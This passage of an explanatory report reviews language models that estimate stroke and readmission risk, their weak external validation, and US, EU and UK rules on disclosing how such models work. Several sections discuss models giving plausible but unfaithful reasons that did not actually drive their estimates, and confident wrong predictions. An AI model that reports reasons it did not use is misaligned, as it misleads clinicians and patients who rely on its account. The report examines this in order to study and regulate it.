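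The model's stated confidence and reasons would have given a doctor little help in deciding when to trust it. Its average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. It also marked which of five areas, such as inflammation or the severity of the bleed, supported its estimate. The model often agreed with the two specialists on the level of risk but chose different areas. The specialists also agreed little with each other about the areas, so the mismatch doesn't show that the model's reasons were wrong. Ay and colleagues didn't remove any of the data to test which areas had affected the model's estimate.

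### Few tests at other hospitals

Most of these results come from a single hospital or database, which is typical of the field. Duarte, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 65 studies of stroke care, published from 2020 to May 2025, in *Systematic Review of Large Language Models and Natural Language Processing*. Of these studies, 94% had no external validation, which leaves about four that tested a model on patients from somewhere else. 62% used past records from one centre, and 85% used private data, which makes it hard for other researchers to check the results.

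The review covers older language software as well as large language models, and it includes tasks other than predicting risk, such as extracting facts from scan reports. Its percentages therefore describe research on stroke and language software in general. The few outside tests still give reason for concern. Duarte and colleagues report that systems combining notes with other data were especially likely to perform worse at a new hospital, and in one example accuracy fell by about 24%.

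A model trained on one hospital's stroke notes may do particularly badly at another, because so much depends on how a doctor words an examination. Duarte and colleagues give examples such as "mild drift", for an arm that sinks slightly when the patient holds it up, and "difficult to assess due to aphasia", for a patient who has trouble with language. The second phrase could describe a patient with a small stroke or a very large one. The model may learn what doctors at the first hospital usually mean by such a phrase, and then misjudge patients at a hospital where doctors use it differently.

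## What developers and hospitals must disclose

Hospitals often depend on the developer to tell them where a stroke or readmission model was tested and on which patients. As of December 2026, the United States is about to drop its most detailed disclosure requirement for developers, and the European Union has postponed its own.

Suppose a language model reads the 78-year-old's discharge note, estimates a 34% risk of readmission within 30 days and lists four reasons: heart failure, two admissions in the past year, missed doses and age. These are the main rules that could apply:

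| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | Exemption since December 2016, current guidance since 29 January 2026 | Clinicians |
| US certification of record systems | Disclosure required since January 2025, ends on 28 December 2026 | Users of the record system |
| EU AI Act: information and human oversight | Starts on 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Hospitals and their staff |
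| EU AI Act: explanation of a decision | Covers a list of uses that leaves out most medical devices | The person affected |

### When software escapes US device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. A law of December 2016 exempts some decision-support software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

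1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

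The readmission model probably meets the first two conditions, since the FDA counts discharge summaries as medical information. Adding hourly heart rate readings would probably make it fail the first condition, because the FDA treats repeated measurements like these as a pattern.

The third condition is harder to meet. The FDA considers software that gives one specific output, rather than options to consider, to be doing more than supporting a decision. But since January 2026, the FDA has said it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. At a town hall in March (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026), an official confirmed that a single risk score can qualify. Such software is still legally a device, and the guidance isn't binding, so the FDA could change its approach without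 a new law. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls it unusual that the FDA made the January changes without asking for public comment.

The FDA's examples show how much the purpose and timing of a prediction matter:

| Prediction | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Doesn't intend to enforce |
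| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Doesn't intend to enforce |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Regulates as a device |

A 30-day readmission estimate falls between these. If a doctor uses it to plan follow-up care, it resembles the transplant example. If a clinic recalculates it every day to decide which heart failure patients need urgent treatment, it is much closer to the last example. The FDA sets no cutoff in days between the two groups.

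### What independent review requires

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data.

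The 78-year-old's doctor should therefore be able to learn that the model reads only the discharge note and how well it has performed on older patients with heart failure. If the software cut off the note before the sentence about missed doses, the doctor should see a warning. The doctor also needs time to consider this information, so software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition.

One of the FDA's examples suggests that a hospital would also need some explanation of the individual estimate. In that example, software proposes follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly stated its purpose and its intended users and patients, but it still fails the fourth condition, partly because clinicians can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

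The list of four reasons seems to satisfy the FDA's wording, but it does so only if those reasons influenced the estimate. If the estimate was high mainly because of one ward's note template, for example, the list omits the key variable.

In practice, an unfaithful list of variables might pass anyway, because the FDA doesn't describe a test for whether the listed variables are the ones that affected the output. At the town hall, an official said that software using a language model may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, but had no specific recommendations on what usability testing could demonstrate this. Since written reasons often leave out facts that affected the output, a developer could supply an unfaithful list without knowing it.

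A developer could also argue that faithfulness isn't necessary, because "independently review" means that the doctor checks the patient's record and forms their own opinion. On this reading, a list that points the doctor to the sentence about missed doses is useful even if that sentence didn't change the estimate. This makes sense for software that matches a patient to a guideline, because the doctor can read the guideline and reach the same recommendation. The argument is weaker for a 34% risk estimate, because the doctor can confirm all four facts and still not know whether they justify 34% or 15%. The list therefore needs to come with evidence that the model's estimates are well calibrated for similar patients.

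### The US label for predictive tools

Separate rules cover electronic record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for them, which hospitals rely on to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a certified system that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must get this information in plain language, on the screen or through a link. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

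These attributes, often called a model card, describe the system rather than the individual estimate. If the readmission model came with a certified record system, the hospital could look up how the developer tested the model, but the rule wouldn't require the four reasons or require them to be faithful if they were given.

The model card requirement is about to end. ONC originally proposed removing it along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, known as HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria but still removes the model card requirement. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026 and its main effective date as 28 December.

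Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the change, summarises ONC's reasons for it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, so bedside reading by clinicians was a poor measure of their value.

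That objection seems right. Leaving safety to the FDA also creates a gap, because the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for many single risk scores. The readmission model could therefore reach a hospital with neither a model card nor an FDA review.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to sign contracts that require vendors to supply the 31 attributes, and to supply them again with every update. It also advises hospitals to record how often staff overrule the software. To show why such records are useful, it cites a Medicare pilot in which software screened requests for treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human review. A large hospital could probably negotiate such a contract, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

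### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the AI Act, which became law in August 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is usually high-risk if it counts as a medical device and needs an outside assessment before sale. The readmission model is probably high-risk if its purpose is to guide a patient's treatment, but a tool sold only for planning staff rotas might not be.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards, which companies need in order to comply. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group and reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

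These dates could change again for medical software. The amendment lets the European Commission limit certain AI Act duties where product law already provides equivalent protection. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal, still under negotiation in spring 2026, to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules altogether.

Three articles of the Act, as adopted in 2024, matter most for the readmission model:

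- **Article 13** requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard its output.
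- **Article 26** requires the hospital to give this oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and to monitor the system in use.

None of these explicitly requires a list of reasons for each patient. A developer could arguably comply by giving only the 34% estimate, with good instructions on what it means and when not to trust it. An unfaithful list could make matters worse, because a doctor who wrongly believes that missed doses explain the estimate is misinterpreting the output. But the Act doesn't use the word "faithful" or set a test for it, and no court can have settled the question yet because the duties haven't started.

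Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or rights, they can ask the organisation that made the decision to explain its main elements and the system's role in it. This right covers only the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for essential public services, so a system isn't covered just because it is a medical device.

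The 78-year-old might have a right to an explanation if a public hospital used the score to decide who was eligible for home nursing. The hospital would then have to explain how the 34% score affected its decision and why it refused the visits. Repeating the model's four reasons might not be enough, since the hospital must explain its own decision. The right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027, when the high-risk rules for these listed uses begin.

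Hospitals already have one duty, to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July amendment weakened this duty, they had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough.

### The UK expert group

In the UK, software intended for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring counts as a medical device. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, brought together clinicians, regulators and data scientists to discuss explanations of AI outputs. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's recommendations, which are not law.

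The group examined three models that predicted heart attacks in 10,000 artificial patients. In one case, a neural network wrongly classified a patient as high risk with 97% confidence. The LIME explanation listed the patient's age, weight and history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke, which are all clinically valid reasons. The group was more worried about the opposite mistake, where a model classifies a high-risk patient as safe with high confidence. Clinicians found the LIME charts hard to read, although the data scientists had thought they were simple.

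In a pilot study, eight other clinicians each judged ten of the artificial patients, then saw the network's prediction, its confidence and the explanations. Alattal and colleagues report that trust and diagnostic accuracy rose overall, but that clinicians' over-reliance on the model raised safety concerns from a legal perspective.

Clinicians copying the model's predictions could explain both results. Before seeing its output, most clinicians were right about six of the ten patients, because they rated too many low-risk patients as high-risk. The model was right about eight. Copying it would have corrected four of the majority's mistakes and added two new ones, including a high-risk patient rated as low-risk, so accuracy would have risen even if nobody had read an explanation. Since the clinicians saw the predictions and explanations together, the pilot can't show which helped.

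### Should the law require explanations?

The best argument for requiring explanations is that they can reveal problems that test scores miss, as the asthma rule did in the pneumonia project. They also give doctors and patients something specific to dispute, which a 34% risk estimate alone does not. If the 78-year-old's list includes missed doses, the patient's daughter can point out that she now fills the pill box.

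Opponents can reply that clinicians often fail to spot a model's errors even with an explanation, and that an explanation may make wrong advice more persuasive. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing. A legal requirement could also be too easy to meet. A language model can easily produce four sensible reasons for any estimate, so a rule that requires only reasons would do little to control the systems whose reasons are least reliable. The hospital might then wrongly assume that an explanation was accurate because it met the requirement.

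The regulators in the UK group suggested that a simpler model might be more suitable than a complex one if it performed about as well. In their example, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.90 and the neural network only 0.80, so there was little reason to use the network and then try to explain it. This advice is harder to follow when the important facts are in a doctor's note, though a language model could still extract them for a simpler model to use.

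If the law requires reasons for each estimate, it should also require evidence that those reasons are faithful. Developers could report deletion tests on a sample of records, covering both the stated reasons and important facts they omit. These tests are imperfect, but they would give hospitals and regulators a way to question reasons that are plausible but unfaithful.
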